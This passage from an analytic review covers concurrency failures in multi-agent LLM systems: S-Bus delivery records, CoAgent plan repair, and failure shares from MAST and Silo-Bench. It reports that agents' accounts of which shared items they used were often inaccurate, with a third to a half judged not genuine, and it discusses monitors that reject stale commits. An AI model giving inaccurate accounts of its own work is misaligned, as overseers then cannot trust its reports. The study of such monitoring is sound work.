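Khan's detectors require a record of what each agent read. Khan's earlier paper, *S-Bus* (2026), gets this record from network traffic. S-Bus is a server between agents and their shared memory. When agents fetch items over HTTP, the server records which version of each item it sent to each agent, so agents don't have to declare what they read. When an agent commits, the server compares those versions with the current ones and rejects the commit if another agent has changed any of the items.

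Khan tested this with four agents that designed a data pipeline together, each writing its own part and reading the others'. With the check off, 590 of 639 commits were based on outdated content, compared with none of 638 with the check on. The check rejected almost one commit for every one that succeeded, and after a rejection the agents fetched the new versions and tried again.

But agents don't fetch an item every time they use it, because they may rely on a copy from earlier in the conversation. On a set of coding tasks, agents fetched the item in the same step for only 26.1% of their references to shared items. The server therefore keeps its record of deliveries for the whole session. In a later test, that record contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used.

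Agents' reports about their own reading are unreliable. Khan had a language model and a person check a sample of 400 cases. The model judged that 32% of the agents' reported uses were not genuine, and the person judged that 49% were not.

Khan concludes from this that the delivery record covers less than 70% of genuine reads, but that doesn't seem to follow. If the record contains nearly everything the agents report, it also contains nearly all the genuine reads among those reports, however many of the reports are false. Over-reporting would do harm if a monitor relied on the reports, because the monitor would reject commits over items the agent never used. The more worrying gap, which the 99.8% doesn't cover, is in reads that agents don't report and the server doesn't deliver, as when another agent quotes the trip date in a message.

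A delivery record shows what an agent could have used, which is all that a causal past requires. It is harder to establish what the agent did use. Khan had a second model read each agent's output and list the items it relied on. GPT-4o found 59% of the uses that agents had reported, and 92% of its answers matched a report. A search for the items' names found only 7% of the reported uses. A monitor that counts every delivered item as read will reject some harmless commits, but when it controls irreversible actions, that is probably better than missing a stale read.

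Up-to-date reads also don't make the agents agree. When several agents wrote one text together, S-Bus preserved every contribution, and all the final texts contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% when later writes overwrote earlier ones.

### Repairing a plan instead of starting again

Rejecting a commit wastes the work behind it. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a rejected agent had to start its whole task again, which happened 0.95 times per trial. The agents took longer than if they had run one after another and used 83% more tokens. Rejections wasted less work in Khan's tests because each one repeated a single generation.

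Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, has the agents repair their plans. It fixes an order among the agents at the start but lets them all work at once. If one agent's write changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and, if it does, redoes only the affected steps. Each tool also registers in advance how to reverse its writes, so that CoAgent can undo and reapply writes that happened in the wrong order.

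If the agent that changes the trip date comes before the flight agent in this order, the flight agent gets a notification, cancels the seat on the 14th and books one on the 21st. If the flight agent comes first, the seat on the 14th is correct by CoAgent's standard, because the flight agent would have booked the same seat if it had finished before the other agent began. The booking is flagged under Khan's definition in both cases. The user presumably wants a seat on the 21st, so equivalence to some sequential order isn't always enough.

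On ten workloads with frequent conflicts, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time. It was 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens. Without coordination, the agents passed 13% of trials.

CoAgent's guarantee holds only if the agents correctly judge which changes affect them. An inexpensive model misjudged this in 5% of trials. A monitor therefore can't treat a notification as proof that the agent made a repair, and still has to check what the agent did next.

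### How many failures are concurrency failures

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures people attribute to poor coordination or communication are really concurrency failures. They support this with percentages from two earlier projects, the agent coordination benchmark *Silo-Bench* (2026) and MAST, a catalogue of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues.

| Kind of failure | Project | Share | Cause that Yang and colleagues assign |
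|---|---|---|---|
| Agents submit too early | *Silo-Bench* | 37.2% | Missing barriers |
| Agents fail to reach consensus | *Silo-Bench* | 29.9% | Conflicting states at the same time |
| Agents are misaligned with each other | MAST | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state |

The percentages are shares of whole categories, and the last column is Yang and colleagues' interpretation of those categories. To measure how often concurrency caused failures, someone would have to check in each run whether a different order of events would have prevented the failure.

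*Silo-Bench* instead attributes its results to agents failing to combine the information they received, even though they exchanged it actively across 1,620 experiments. A barrier helps an agent that would otherwise submit before the last message arrives, but not one that has every message and still draws the wrong conclusion.

The figure from MAST is also uncertain. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives 32.3% for the same category, perhaps from a different version of the data. Parakhin links one failure in MAST to outdated state: an agent loses part of its conversation history and reverts to an earlier state. This failure accounts for 2.8% and can happen to an agent that works alone. The paper on S-Bus also credits MAST with finding that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, but LangGraph isn't among the seven frameworks that Khan later lists for the public MAST data.

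Khan ran the detector for stale generation on those data and found no cases in 600 runs. This is closer to a measurement, but it covers less than half of the 1,242 published runs, because the conversion software couldn't handle the formats of the rest. Few of the 600 involved an agent reading a shared item that another agent could then change. The result therefore shows that stale generation is rare in teams that mostly talk to each other, but not how common it is in teams with shared memory.

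A more direct test is to change the concurrency control and count the failures that disappear. Yang and colleagues cite such a result for CAID, a system of coding agents. Giving each agent a separate working copy, with checks before merging, raised the success rate from 55.5% to 63.3%, which removed about a sixth of the failures. Lyu and colleagues found that coordination removed most of the failures in their tests, but they had chosen workloads in which agents conflict. An operator could estimate the share of failures caused by concurrency in a particular team by running the same tasks with the agents working one at a time and comparing the results.
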